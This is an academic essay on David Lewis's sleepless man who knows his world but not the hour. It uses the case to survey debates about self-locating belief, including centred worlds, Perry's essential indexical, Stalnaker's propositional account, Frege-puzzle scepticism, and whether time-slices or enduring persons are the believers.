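# Lewis's Insomniac: Knowing the World but Not the Time

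## What the insomniac knows and what he lacks

The insomniac is a thought experiment about a man who does not know what time it is. It is one of a few examples philosophers use to discuss self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who one is, where one is or what time it is, rather than about what the world is like. Several of these examples involve people who are lost or have lost their memory.

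The American philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes a man who lies awake for hours, as he does most nights. His state of mind changes little. He does not keep track of the time, and all through the night he wonders what time it is. He knows "well enough" what sort of world he lives in, what path his life takes through space and time, and what the various stretches of that life are like. He even knows that the date is the night of 13–14 February 1978, and that he is sleepless for the whole of it and never sure of the hour. Yet at 3:49 a.m. he does not know that it is 3:49 a.m. Lewis goes on to argue that, strictly, it is a momentary slice of the man that wonders, not the whole man, but one can ask what knowledge is missing without settling that.

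The question is hard because of a view of belief that Lewis himself had held until shortly before. A possible world is a complete way for things to be, including all of history, and a proposition is a set of possible worlds. For instance, the proposition that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is the set of all worlds where it does. To believe a proposition is to take one's own world to be in the set, and to learn something is to rule out worlds that might have been one's own. On the view Lewis attacks, all belief works like this. The view is attractive because beliefs and desires together cause what people do, and it is easier to explain how if their objects are all of one kind and stand in simple logical relations. A familiar defect is that the view treats 2 + 2 = 4 and 123 + 456 = 579 as the same proposition, since both are true at every world, though a person might believe one and not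 the other. Lewis sets this problem aside, since the insomniac's trouble is not a failure to calculate. He invites the reader, if need be, to imagine hyper-rational thinkers who never get their sums wrong.

The view faces a problem because a proposition is true or false of a whole world. The actual world is either in the set or not, and that doesn't change between midnight and dawn. A man who believes at 3:49 that it is 3:49 is right, but if he believes it twenty minutes later he is wrong, though he is still in the same world. So no single set of worlds can be what he believes both times.

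### How much the man knows

The insomniac knows "well enough", but he does not know every fact there is, and there may be any number of facts about the night that he has never learned. *Indexicals & De Se Attitudes* (Holton 2005), a handout for a course at MIT, lists him with two other cases to illustrate that beliefs about the world, however many, will not tell a person where he is in it. A student who meets the three cases together may well conclude, mistakenly, that the insomniac knows every fact.

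The other two cases differ from his on this point. Rudolf Lingens, invented by the philosopher John Perry, is an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. He learns more about the world by reading a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he still does not know that he is Lingens or that he is in aisle five on floor six. Lewis remarks that the library has plenty of books but no little map with a dot marked "location of this map". But Lingens could always read another book, and an opponent could hope that the next one would help.

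Lewis adds the case of two gods who inhabit the same world and know exactly which world it is, so they know every proposition true at it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests this may be because each sees every part of the world equally well and so can't tell where he is looking from. If one of them found out which god he was, he would know more than before, but he wouldn't know any more propositions, because he already knew every true one.

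When Lewis introduces the insomniac three sections later, he thinks he has already made the case against propositions with Lingens and the gods. He uses the insomniac to show what sort of thing does the wondering, and for that purpose the man only has to know his world "well enough". To use the insomniac himself as an argument against propositions, one would have to fill in the rest of his knowledge. Ball does this in effect in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts?* with a "Temporal God", who lives for many years and knows every proposition true at her world, but does not know whether it is now a certain morning in January or a certain hour after noon in March.

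### The argument from ignorance

Give the insomniac the same knowledge, then, and leave him awake. The argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) sets out for the gods carries over to him with small changes:

1. At 3:49 the man knows every proposition that is true at his world.
2. At 3:49 he does not know that it is 3:49.
3. If knowing that it is 3:49 were a matter of knowing some proposition, that proposition would be true at his world, and by step 1 he would already know it.
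4. So knowing that it is 3:49 is not a matter of knowing a proposition, and sets of worlds cannot be the objects of all belief.

The argument has the same form as the "knowledge argument" against materialism in the philosophy of mind, in which someone has all the knowledge of one kind but is still ignorant of something, so there must be knowledge of another kind. Few would dispute that the conclusion follows. The dispute is over whether steps 1 and 2 can both be true, and Lewis offers little support for this beyond the remark that the gods' predicament is surely possible. Opponents deny that both steps can be true, and each suggests a proposition that the man must be missing if he does not know the time.

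Ball mentions one such opponent in a footnote, the A-theorist, who holds that there is an objective and changing fact about which moment is present. An A-theorist could say that a full description of the actual world must include what time it is, so a man who doesn't know the time doesn't know which world is actual. Ball dismisses this idea because it would make "it is actually 3:49" a necessary truth. That is too quick, since on the usual logic of "actually" any truth yields a necessity of that form. A better reply is that a world with a present moment built into it is not a world in Lewis's sense, because a single history of the universe would correspond to many such worlds, one for each moment. The A-theorist can find a proposition that the man is missing only by distinguishing propositions as finely as times, which is most of what the argument was meant to establish. The view would also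 leave the two gods unexplained, since their ignorance has nothing to do with time.

### A dog barks at 3:49

A more down-to-earth suggestion is that the man lacks only the right description of his situation. Suppose that a dog barks just once that night, at 3:49, and he hears it. If he knows that the night's only bark comes at 3:49, he can work out the time, so an ordinary fact about the world seems to be what he needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about Lingens. If Lingens believes he is the only bearded man in a plaid shirt who is reading a biography of Lingens, he can find out where he is by learning where that man is. Most people usually have some description that they believe fits only them.

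Lewis anticipates this. He says that Lingens can use his books only because he also believes he is in a certain perceptual situation, which is true of some inhabitants of a world and false of others. So the belief Lingens starts with is already one that no set of worlds captures. The insomniac likewise reasons from "the only bark of the night comes at 3:49" and "I am hearing a bark now" to "it is 3:49". The first premise is a proposition, but the second is not, because it is true at 3:49 and false a minute earlier in the same world.

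According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this answer has some merit, but it makes the defender rely on his own theory of what the man's perceptual belief is, when the argument was supposed to rest on a case whose description everyone could accept. This complaint has some force in the Lingens case but less in the insomniac's, because the passage of time separates the two premises. At midnight, the man who knows every proposition already knew about the bark, but he could not tell the time from it. At 3:49 he still knows about it, and now he can. So what he has gained in between cannot be the proposition about the bark. Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, draw the general contrast. Objective information can by itself solve the problem of someone who does not realise that the evening star is the morning star, but not that of someone who does not know who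 he is or what time it is.

We can also answer the suggestion without a theory of perception if we remove the dog, and this answer explains why the man's state of mind matters. If every stretch of the night feels the same to him, no description of his experience fits only one moment, so he cannot use his knowledge of the world to work out the time. But Lewis says only that the man's state of mind changes little. That is enough to keep an ordinary insomniac ignorant, since nobody has a minute-by-minute record of his own itches and stray thoughts. A man who knew every proposition would have such a record. If the itch he feels now were the only one like it that night, he could find it in the record and learn the time. For him to remain ignorant, at least two moments of the night must be exactly alike from the inside.

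The insomniac of 1979 is an everyday figure who, for all Lewis tells us, might lack some fact. An insomniac who lacked none would be a rather strange creature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same shift across the literature, towards mirror-image universes and pairs of amnesiacs with identical experiences, and notes the natural worry that intuitions about such cases are a poor basis for choosing a theory. The worry seems fair, but it does not affect the point about the bark, which needs no duplicates.

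### Worlds that differ only in which is which

Cases of exact duplicates allow a separate reply from haecceitists, who believe that two worlds can be alike in every quality and differ only in which individual plays which part (a haecceity is a thing's "thisness", whatever makes it that thing and no other). Lewis works out what they might say about the gods. Besides the gods' world, W, there is a world V that is just like it except that the gods have changed places. The god on the tallest mountain may know everything about the qualities of his world without knowing whether it is W or V. The proposition he lacks is the one he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain", which is true at W and false at V.

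The same could hold of the insomniac. Call two of his indistinguishable wakeful moments *a* and *b*. In W, *a* falls at 2:10 and *b* at 3:49. In V, the times are swapped. Not knowing the time would then be not knowing whether W or V is actual.

Lewis replies by granting all of this and letting the god know that his world is W. This rules out V, but W still has two mountains on which, for all he knows, he might be living. He knows the proposition that he would express by "I am on the tallest mountain", since he knows every proposition true at W, but he does not know that his sentence expresses it. If he were the other god, as he thinks he might be, the same words would express a different proposition, one that he knows to be false. Likewise, the insomniac may know that *a* comes at 2:10 and *b* at 3:49 without knowing whether the moment he is living through is *a* or *b*.

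This answer works against anyone who agrees that the man could know that W is actual and still wonder what time it is, but a determined opponent will deny that he could.

### Stalnaker: not knowing which world is actual

Robert Stalnaker, a determined opponent of Lewis's view, has defended propositions as the contents of belief for decades and developed his account of self-location in *Our Knowledge of the Internal World* (2008). He holds that a person who is unsure where or when he is in the world is always also unsure which world he is in. *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* (Milano 2018) illustrates the idea with Emily, who is woken in the night by a noise. She takes it to be her neighbour leaving for an early flight, but cannot remember whether he said he would leave at four o'clock or five. Each candidate time therefore belongs to a different possible world. Then she notices that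 birds are singing, which they do not do long before dawn, and concludes that it is five. This rules out the world where he leaves at four, just as ordinary evidence rules out possible worlds.

Many real cases of insomnia are like Emily's. The test case is a man who has two indistinguishable moments in one night, and for this case Stalnaker appeals to the thought the man is having. Weatherson's sympathetic *Stalnaker on Sleeping Beauty* (2011) and Schwarz's critical *Stalnaker on self-location II* explain this move in much the same way. Two thoughts can be alike in every respect and still be distinct. The man can pick out the particular thought he is having and ask whether it occurs at 2:10 or at 3:49. It occurs at 2:10 in some possible worlds and at 3:49 in others, and he does not know which kind of world he is in.

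This resembles the haecceitist's reply, but it comes with a reason for rejecting step 1. A review of *Our Knowledge of the Internal World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the reason as the idea that a subject may be able to represent some distinctions between possibilities only from within a certain context. In Weatherson's example, a woman who goes to sleep on Sunday cannot yet single out a particular later awakening. Once she is in it, she can, and she can then grasp a new set of propositions. Likewise, the insomniac at midnight cannot pick out the thought he will have at 3:49. When he has it, he can ask when it occurs, and to answer that is to know the time. He therefore never knows all the true propositions while still wondering what time it is.

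Stalnaker (2020), in *The essential contextual*, complains that accounts like Lewis's make it hard to understand how people communicate self-locating information, though even the amnesiacs of the literature can talk with others. Memory raises a similar problem. Weatherson imagines waking at night, coming to believe that it is midnight, and judging the next day that this may have been a mistake. The sleeper is obviously not doubting in the morning that it is midnight now. Weatherson thinks the best a follower of Lewis can do is to find a description of the earlier belief and doubt that the belief which fits it occurred at midnight. If the sleeper had many similar thoughts that night, there may be no description that fits just one. For Stalnaker, the sleeper doubts in the morning the same proposition he believed at night, and it is about a single thought. This is an advantage of Stalnaker's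 account, and it is clearest when the night's thoughts are much alike.

It also makes action harder to explain. Suppose that the man has to take a pill at 3:49. If he believes during the night that this thought occurs at 3:49, he reaches for the pill. At breakfast he believes the same proposition about the same thought but does not reach for the pill, so the proposition alone does not explain the difference. Schwarz gives another example, in which two people want to meet and both know that one must turn left and the other right. They share all their beliefs and desires about the world, yet they turn different ways. Stalnaker does mark, in each world that a believer leaves open, where the believer takes himself to be. Schwarz finds it unclear how these marks are supposed to affect action, and points out that Lewis's finer-grained contents explain action with no change to ordinary decision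 theory.

The marks come with a rule. Write (*w*, *c*) for a world *w* with a position *c* marked in it, and let *R* relate (*w*, *c*) to (*w*′, *c*′) when someone at *c* in *w* leaves it open that he is at *c*′ in *w*′. Stalnaker requires that

if (*w*, *c*) *R* (*w*′, *c*′) and (*w*, *c*) *R* (*w*′, *c*″), then *c*′ = *c*″.

Nobody ever leaves open two positions in the same world. The gods, as Lewis describes them, break this rule. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* counts the impossibility of such gods as a point in the rule's favour. But it also shows that on a simple semantics for "knows" built on Stalnaker models, a person can know something without knowing that he knows it. Stalnaker does not want this result.

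Weber's *Indexical Beliefs and Communication* argues that the whole proposal fails. Milano reports that one of his objections is that ordinary people break the rule too. Emily might think it possible that similar noises wake her twice in the night, and that by the second waking she has forgotten the first. If she leaves open that she is in such a world and this is the earlier waking, she ought to leave open that it is the later one. The world doesn't have to be actual, as long as she hasn't ruled it out. Stalnaker can split that world into two, one where this is the earlier waking and one where it is the later. His published answer was more general. He treats the rule as a starting assumption that is plausible in itself and fits his views on metaphysics and reference, not as something he has to prove. Milano observes that this does little to meet the objection.

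Schwarz applies the rule to two ideal inquirers, A and B, who begin with no information and end up knowing everything, including who they are. A can never have left open being B in the actual world, because A's own position in that world is still open at the end, and the rule allows only one open position per world. So before getting any evidence, A was already certain of being A if the world turned out that way. No one really starts from a blank slate, but Bayesian theories of evidence constantly use this fiction. Schwarz also objects that it seems possible to believe that it is Monday while having no conscious thought at all, in which case there is no thought whose date could be in question.

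Perhaps the most telling objection to the propositional account concerns people who know everything. In *Being at the Centre*, Weber lets Lewis's two gods find out which mountain is whose. Both can then exclude every world except the same one, so on the propositional account they believe exactly the same thing, even though one thinks he lives on the tallest mountain and the other thinks he lives on the coldest. The same problem arises for the insomniac if he knows everything, including the time, at 2:10 and again at 3:49. Weber thinks that defenders of propositions can answer the objection only by treating such beliefs as directly about the individual or the moment itself, and that they must then accept that everyone, at every time *t*, is certain that the present time is *t*. On that account, the insomniac was in one sense certain of the time all night, even while he wondered what it was.

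## Centred contents and Perry's rival account

A theory of belief has to identify what the insomniac lacks, if it is not a set of worlds. Lewis replaces propositions with properties as the objects of belief. On his theory, to believe something is to self-ascribe a property, that is, to take oneself to have it. When the insomniac finally reads the clock, he self-ascribes the property of being at 3:49 a.m.

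For Lewis, a property is the set of all possible beings that have it, and a being can have a property purely through its relations to other things. Inhabiting a world where a certain glue dissolves in acetone is therefore a property, shared by all and only the inhabitants of such worlds. Every proposition likewise has a matching property, that of inhabiting a world where the proposition holds. Two different propositions never match the same property, because some world belongs to one and not the other, and an inhabitant of that world would both have and lack the shared property. A theorist can therefore replace propositions with properties without losing anything. Propositions cannot replace all properties, because many properties, such as living on the tallest mountain or being at 3:49 a.m., belong to some inhabitants of a world and not to others.

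Lewis calls belief *de dicto* when a proposition could serve as its object. He calls self-ascription in general belief *de se*, "about oneself", and treats *de dicto* belief as a special case of it. He motivates the general case by picturing possible believers as a population spread out over worlds as well as over places and times. If someone believes that the glue dissolves, he places himself among the inhabitants of worlds where it does. If beliefs can do that, it would be arbitrary to deny that they can also place him at a certain hour. Few philosophers share Lewis's view that other worlds are real places with real inhabitants, but one can treat worlds as abstract descriptions and keep the rest of the theory.

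### Worlds with a marked position

Most later writers put the theory in terms of centred worlds, an idea that Lewis credits to W. V. Quine. Quine imagined a cat running from a dog and wanting to get onto a roof. Suppose the object of the cat's desire is the set of possible worlds where it reaches the roof. Some worlds contain many similar cats, dogs and roofs, with one cat safe on a roof and another in a dog's jaws, so it is unclear whether the cat wants such a world or fears it. Quine suggested marking a point in each world, at the centre of gravity of a cat's pineal gland. The cat then wants the worlds where the marked cat is on a roof and fears those where the dog has caught the marked cat. Quine did not adopt this theory in the end. Lewis points out that it amounts to his own, since a set of marked worlds corresponds to the property of being a cat at one of the marks.

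The mark is hard to define. Liao (2012), in *What Are Centered Worlds?*, shows that a point in space and time cannot distinguish two individuals who occupy the same place at once, and that a person and a time cannot distinguish a time traveller's two appearances at the same moment. If the insomniac travelled back in time to spend the same night in a second bed, he would be awake twice at 3:49 and could wonder which of the two he was. Liao argues that Lewis took the marked position as basic rather than defining it by times and places. A world, a time and a person are enough for the original case, in which the insomniac spends the night only once.

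Ninan (2013) states the theory this way in *Self-Location and Other-Location*. A triple (*w*, *t*, *x*) represents the world *w* with the individual *x* marked at time *t*. A triple is compatible with what someone believes if *x* has, at *t* in *w*, every property that the believer takes himself to have. The content of a belief is a set *q* of triples. Someone believes *q* if every triple compatible with his beliefs is in *q*, and his belief is true if the triple of his world, the present time and himself is in *q*.

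Suppose that the insomniac knows everything about his world except whether it will rain at dawn, and that he has narrowed the time down to four possibilities. Let R be the world with rain and D the dry one. The individual is the same throughout, so we can leave him out, and eight centred worlds remain:

| | 1:49 | 2:49 | 3:49 | 4:49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rain at dawn** | (R, 1:49) | (R, 2:49) | (R, 3:49) | (R, 4:49) |
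| **Dry at dawn** | (D, 1:49) | (D, 2:49) | (D, 3:49) | (D, 4:49) |

The proposition that it will rain is the top row, and a reliable forecast of rain narrows the man's possibilities to its four points. Learning more about the world cannot narrow them further, because all four points belong to one world. A clock that reads 3:49 picks out a column, so the forecast and the clock together leave a single point. With two worlds there are only 2² = 4 propositions, including the one true at both worlds and the one true at neither. The eight points form 2⁸ = 256 sets, so 252 of the contents that Lewis's theory allows match no proposition.

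Some evidence cuts across both rows and columns. Suppose the man knows that the wind will start at three if rain is coming and at four if it isn't, and will blow until morning. When he hears the wind, the points (R, 3:49), (R, 4:49) and (D, 4:49) remain. He has learned something about the weather and the hour together that he couldn't split into one fact about the world and another about the time.

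Desires work the same way. Lewis, writing shortly before the end of a season of graduate admissions, looks forward to sitting by the fire and thinking "Thank goodness that's over!" He wants to be at a time after the chore ends. He will not be pleased merely to live in a world where it ends on a certain Wednesday, since he already knew that while he was still discontented. Similarly, an insomniac who longs for morning wants to be at a time when it is morning, not just in a world where morning comes, since it comes in every world he thinks might be his.

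### The same guess, right and wrong

Lewis also argues from a case Perry invented, in which a madman called Heimson believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Lewis supposes that Heimson's head matches Hume's in every way that bears on what he believes. Each man believes that he himself is Hume, but only Hume is right. Since they live in the same world, if they believe the same thing, it cannot be a proposition. On Lewis's theory, both self-ascribe the property of being Hume, which only Hume has.

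The insomniac can play both parts. Suppose that at 1:49 he guesses that it is 3:49, forgets the guess, and makes it again two hours later in exactly the same frame of mind. Both times, the content of his belief is the 3:49 column of the table. He is wrong at 1:49 because his own position is outside that column, and right at 3:49 because his position is then inside it.

One could deny that he believes the same thing both times. Lewis thinks this would defeat the purpose of assigning contents to beliefs, which is to describe states of the head by their causes and effects. Many philosophers disagree. Externalists hold that what people believe depends partly on their surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's example, Oscar lives on Earth and has a double on a distant planet where the oceans and rain are made of a different liquid, which contains no hydrogen. Both say "Water contains hydrogen", but only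 Oscar is right. Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, points out that Lewis's reasoning applies equally well to the two Oscars and to Hume and Heimson, so it may not reveal anything special about beliefs about oneself. A follower of Lewis can answer that Oscar's belief is self-locating too, since it concerns the liquid on his own planet. Externalists will still reject Lewis's premise, and Ninan thinks it would be strange if the case for self-locating belief depended on refuting them.

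But if the insomniac's guess that it is 3:49 is about the time at which he makes it, as the externalist says, then at 1:49 he believes the impossible proposition that 1:49 is 3:49, and at 3:49 he believes that 3:49 is 3:49, which he has never doubted. Neither sounds like a guess about the time. The externalist therefore needs something besides the proposition to describe what the insomniac is doing, and Perry suggests what that could be.

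### The professor who sat still

Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* appeared in 1979, the same year as Lewis's paper. It describes a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and knows that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, then suddenly gets up. He would explain this by saying that he came to believe that the meeting starts now. Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry calls this "now" essential because the explanation fails without it. "He believed that the meeting starts at noon" does not explain why he moved, because he had believed that all along. It seems to only because we assume he also knew that it was noon. In a later retelling by Perry, Jane says that her committee meets at noon, glances at her watch, and dashes off saying that it meets now.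 Both remarks seem to express the same proposition about 12 p.m. on Wednesday, but only the second explains to her colleague why she is leaving.

If "now" stands in for some description of the moment that the professor has in mind, then, as with the dog's bark, he must also believe that the description fits the present moment before it can help him. Perry adds that the professor may have no accurate description of the moment. People can correctly believe that it is now time to rake the leaves without having any concept that fits only that moment.

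A proposal closer to Lewis's lets the truth of a proposition vary with time, so that "My meeting starts now" expresses something true at noon and false at eleven. Perry replies by imagining that the professor studies indexicals. The professor has written that sentence on his board and has believed for hours that what it expresses is true for him at noon. When noon comes, he still believes this but stays seated. So believing that a centred content is true at a certain time is not enough to make someone move.

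Lewis can agree, because the professor at his board has not self-ascribed the property of being at the start of his meeting. But the example shows how heavily Lewis's account depends on self-ascription. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose book *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) attacks the whole tradition that began with Perry and Lewis, complain that Lewis leaves this notion unexplained. Ninan acknowledges that his definition of compatibility already uses the idea of taking oneself to have a property, so it describes the contents of such beliefs without reducing them to anything simpler. This is a limit of the theory, but a weak reason to prefer propositions, since a theory of propositions must also explain what it is to believe one.

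Perry keeps ordinary propositions as the objects of belief, but distinguishes them from belief states, which are the ways people believe them. Sentences with indexicals are useful for classifying these states. All the responsible professors who have ever said "The department meeting is starting now" were in the same belief state. It makes those just down the hall go to the meeting, those across campus curse and feel guilty, and those on leave smile. They do not all believe the same proposition, because they are thinking of different meetings at different times. A belief state can be treated as a function from a person and a time to the proposition that the person believes by being in that state at that time.

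Keeping a belief therefore often means changing one's belief state. The professor passes from "The meeting will begin" to "The meeting is beginning" and, if he is slow, to "The meeting has begun". He believes the same thing of noon throughout, but what he ought to do changes from getting ready to leaving to apologising. Rip Van Winkle, who slept for twenty years, woke up in the same belief states he had fallen asleep in, and so he had many new beliefs, most of them false.

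### Perry and Lewis on the insomniac

The insomniac has a milder form of Rip Van Winkle's problem. He knows that his states need to change as the night goes on, but not by how much. On Perry's account, he lacks a belief state, not a proposition. All night he believes of 3:49 that it is 3:49, but he is not in a position to believe it through the state expressed by "It is now 3:49". His two guesses are the same state at two times, which yields an impossible proposition at 1:49 and a trivial one at 3:49. For Lewis, the two guesses have the same content, which is false at 1:49 and true at 3:49.

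Lewis restates Perry's theory in his own terms. Each belief has two objects. One is a pair, such as Heimson and the property of being Hume, and the belief is true if the individual has the property. The other is a function from believers to such pairs, and this is what Hume and Heimson share. Lewis then shows that his own theory fits inside Perry's. Whenever Lewis would say that someone self-ascribes a property *X*, Perry can say that the pair consists of that person and *X*, and that the function takes any believer *Y* to the pair of *Y* and *X*. Perry's theory must therefore work at least as well as Lewis's. But Lewis finds it more complicated, and he doubts that "the extra complexity buys anything".

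Perry's account might explain agreement. If Heimson convinces his psychiatrist that he is Hume, the psychiatrist believes that Heimson is Hume, not that he himself is, and Perry's pairs supply something they both believe. If the insomniac thinks "It is raining now" at 3:49 and "It was raining then" at breakfast, there is also a good sense in which he has kept his belief. Lewis accounts for both cases using self-ascription together with facts outside the head. On his definition, a person ascribes *X* to a thing under a relation *Z* if he bears *Z* to that thing alone and self-ascribes the property of bearing *Z* to exactly one thing, which has *X*. At breakfast the man might ascribe rain to 3:49 under the relation "the time when I last heard the gutter", having ascribed rain to the same time under a different relation during the night. Lewis does not count these ascriptions as further beliefs,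 because they follow from what the man self-ascribes and how he is related to that time.

Perry's account of agreement also has a fault, which Ninan illustrates with two people who do not know that one of them is called DN. The same problem arises with time. Suppose that at 3:49 the insomniac and his wife are both wrong about the hour. He thinks it is later, and believes that it is raining now but was dry at 3:49. She thinks it is earlier, and believes that it is dry now but will be raining at 3:49. On Perry's theory, both believe of 3:49 that it is raining and also that it is dry. The theory therefore implies that they agree on both points, even though they would argue if either of them mentioned the weather.

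Ninan remarks that it is not entirely clear whether Lewis and Perry differ in substance or only in words. In the insomniac's case, at least, it is hard to find a question about what he knows or will do that they would answer differently.

### Two names for one time

Sceptics think that neither theory was needed. Gottlob Frege's puzzle about names is that a rational person can believe that Hesperus is bright without believing that Phosphorus is, though both are names for Venus. Every theory of belief has to deal with this puzzle, and Cappelen and Dever, and Ofra Magidor in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015), argue that the famous examples of self-locating belief are only more cases of it. In Perry's best-known example, he follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realises that he is that shopper. Cappelen and Dever rewrite the story with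 a narrator who is looking for a messy Clark Kent and keeps passing Superman, until he realises that they are the same man. The discovery changes what the narrator does, yet nobody thinks that the case calls for a new theory of content. On this view, "now" and "noon" are likewise two names for one time, and the professor has failed to notice this.

Much of this seems right. Ninan rejects the sceptics' conclusion but accepts that the cases of the shopper and Lingens look like Frege cases, and says that the case of the two gods may be one too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that self-locating beliefs could still be a distinctive category. Even if Perry believed the same proposition all along, he came to believe it in a way that he could not have reached by describing the shopper or pointing at a man in a mirror.

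Ninan looks for the difference in cases where nobody is confused about who is who. Two hikers are in the woods when a bear begins to chase one of them. They agree about which of them it is chasing and that it will maul him unless he curls up into a ball, and neither wants him to be mauled. He curls up and his friend calls for help. If people who agree believe the same propositions, and people with the same beliefs and desires act alike, other things being equal, then the friend should curl up too. So no single kind of content can account for both when people agree and what they do. Ordinary names do not seem to cause this conflict. If two people agree that Mark Twain is buried in Elmira and both want to visit his grave, both will look for a way to get to Elmira.

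Ninan leaves beliefs about time to future work, but the professor fits the pattern if he has a good watch and checks it constantly. He then knows what time it is at both eleven and noon. His belief about when the meeting starts and his desire to be there stay the same, yet he sits still at eleven and gets up at noon. He has to keep finding out what time it is, whereas someone who has learned that Hesperus is Phosphorus need not learn it again.

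A follower of Frege can reply that at noon the word "now" presents noon in a special way, so the professor grasps a new thought. Frege held that each person thinks of himself in a way that nobody else can. A person could have the corresponding thoughts about time only at a certain moment. Perry admitted that he had no decisive argument against such thoughts of "limited accessibility", but he saw no need to believe in them. Ninan argues that anyone who treats belief as a simple relation to a content, and wants that content to explain action, will probably have to accept either Lewis's contents, whose truth varies, or Frege's, which only some people can grasp. The puzzle about Hesperus and Phosphorus does not force this choice.

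### What the professor is able to do

Cappelen and Dever explain action differently. They imagine a god who thinks "The door is closed", and immediately the door is closed. This god acts without having any thoughts about itself. Humans have more limited powers, and Cappelen and Dever use these limits to explain why people with the same beliefs do different things. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, Mike's trousers are on fire. Mike and Andy both know this, and both want Mike to drop to the ground and roll. Mike does so because he can do it directly, whereas Andy can only shout at him.

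Ninan replies that this depends on describing the action as "the action that Mike rolls". Andy cannot perform that action, but he can roll. It would be absurd to say that no two people can do the same thing, so the sceptic still has to explain why Andy stays on his feet. The encyclopedia also cites Stephan Torre's *In Defense of De Se Content* (2018) on whether an action can be fully explained without mentioning self-locating beliefs at any stage.

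This explanation has more trouble with the professor, because he is one person who can walk down the hall at eleven just as well as at noon, with the same belief about when the meeting starts and the same wish to be on time. A sceptic could build the time into the action, as Cappelen and Dever build in the person, and say that he is able to perform the action of leaving at noon only at noon. That would explain why he does not perform it at eleven, but not why, in Perry's story, he is still in his chair at noon. He is then able to leave at noon, wants to be on time and believes that the meeting starts at noon, yet he does not get up until he realises what time it is. The explanation also fails to cover a professor whose watch is an hour fast. He sets off at eleven, when he is not able to perform the action of leaving at noon, and the obvious reason is that he believes it is noon.

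The sceptic could still say that the sight of the clock moves him directly, with no belief in between, as the hour sets off an alarm. The encyclopedia allows that there could be agents who act without self-locating beliefs, and asks if it is an empirical question whether humans are like that. The professor does not seem to be such an agent, because the same glance at the clock might make him hurry, phone to apologise or stay where he is, depending on what else he believes and wants, while an alarm's response to the hour does not depend on beliefs or desires.

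Suppose that Cappelen and Dever's god could also make the door close at noon just by thinking "The door closes at noon". That god would not need a clock. But the professor has been thinking all morning that he will leave for the meeting at noon, and he is still in his chair when noon comes.

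## Who is ignorant: a time-slice or a lasting person

The professor who gets up at noon is the same man who sat still at eleven, and it is natural to say that one man believed different things at different times. Lewis describes such cases in another way. For most of his paper he takes believers to be ordinary people who last for decades. He brings in the insomniac to argue that some beliefs belong to something much briefer, a "more-or-less momentary" time-slice of a person. His reasoning goes like this:

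1. A man who wonders what time it is lacks some knowledge.
2. He does not lack a proposition, because he knows well enough what sort of world he lives in.
3. So he must be failing to self-ascribe some property.
4. The whole man, who extends through every minute of the night, has no such property left to discover. He occupies 3:49, but he also occupies 2:10, and he knows both facts.
5. The slice of him at 3:49 does have a property that it fails to self-ascribe, that of being at 3:49.
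6. So it is the slice, not the whole man, that fails to locate itself.

Steps 5 and 6 clearly depend on people having temporal parts, since the 3:49 slice must exist and be capable of belief. Step 4 depends on Lewis's decision, near the start of his paper, to count as properties only what a thing has or lacks outright. We might say that a road is wide in one county and narrow in the next, but he would say that one segment is wide and another narrow. If being at 3:49 is a property in this sense, the man cannot have it at 3:49 and lose it a minute later, so only a segment of him can have it.

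Lewis compares this with some philosophers' view that Adam is a vast aggregate with a part in each of many possible worlds. Lewis replies that this aggregate is not a single believer, because its parts are causally isolated and each has its own attitudes. He then makes what he calls a parallel assumption about time. But the parallel is imperfect, because an insomniac's slices are not isolated, and each gets nearly all its beliefs from the one before.

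### A man who is wholly present

Many philosophers, called endurantists, deny that people have temporal parts and hold that a person is wholly present at every moment of his life. Perdurantists such as Lewis hold that only a part of him is present at each moment. The endurantist D. H. Mellor remarks that hardly anyone would say that only parts of Hillary and Tenzing climbed only a part of Everest in 1953. For an endurantist, the thinker at 3:49 is the man himself, and he believes some things at 3:49 that he does not believe at breakfast.

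Torre, in *Tense, Timely Action and Self-Ascription*, shows that the theory of self-ascription can take either form. Let *S* be a person, *t* a time and *e* an event. The version for slices is:

A person *S* believes at time *t* that an event *e* is happening now if and only if *S* has a time-slice at *t* that self-ascribes the property of being simultaneous with *e*.

The version for enduring people is:

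At *t*, *S* believes that *e* is happening now if and only if, at *t*, *S* self-ascribes the relation of being-simultaneous-with-*e*-at.

Suppose a night train leaves the station at 3:49, too far away for the insomniac to hear. If the ignorant subject is a time-slice, the insomniac's 3:49 slice has the property of being simultaneous with the train's departure but does not self-ascribe it. If the subject is the lasting person, he fails to self-ascribe a relation instead, the one a person bears to a time when the train leaves at that time. He bears it to 3:49 and to no other minute of the night, but at 3:49 he does not self-ascribe it.

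Torre turns to relations because of a puzzle about change. A man who stands at one o'clock and sits at two is first straight and then bent, and nothing can be both outright. Perdurantists say that one slice of him is straight and another is bent. Endurantists commonly answer that the man bears the straight-at relation to one o'clock and the bent-at relation to two o'clock. On this view he is not bent outright, so being bent outright cannot be the property he self-ascribes when he believes that he is bent now.

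In Torre's example, a doctor tells a patient on antibiotics not to drink alcohol until 10 June, when he will be healthy. On 10 June the patient goes to a bar without knowing the date and orders a seltzer. He believes that he is healthy on some day or other, and after asking a friend what the doctor said, he believes that he is healthy on 10 June. Both beliefs ascribe a property that he has once and for all, and neither makes him change his order. When he learns that today is 10 June, he self-ascribes the relation *being healthy at*, pours away the seltzer and orders a beer.

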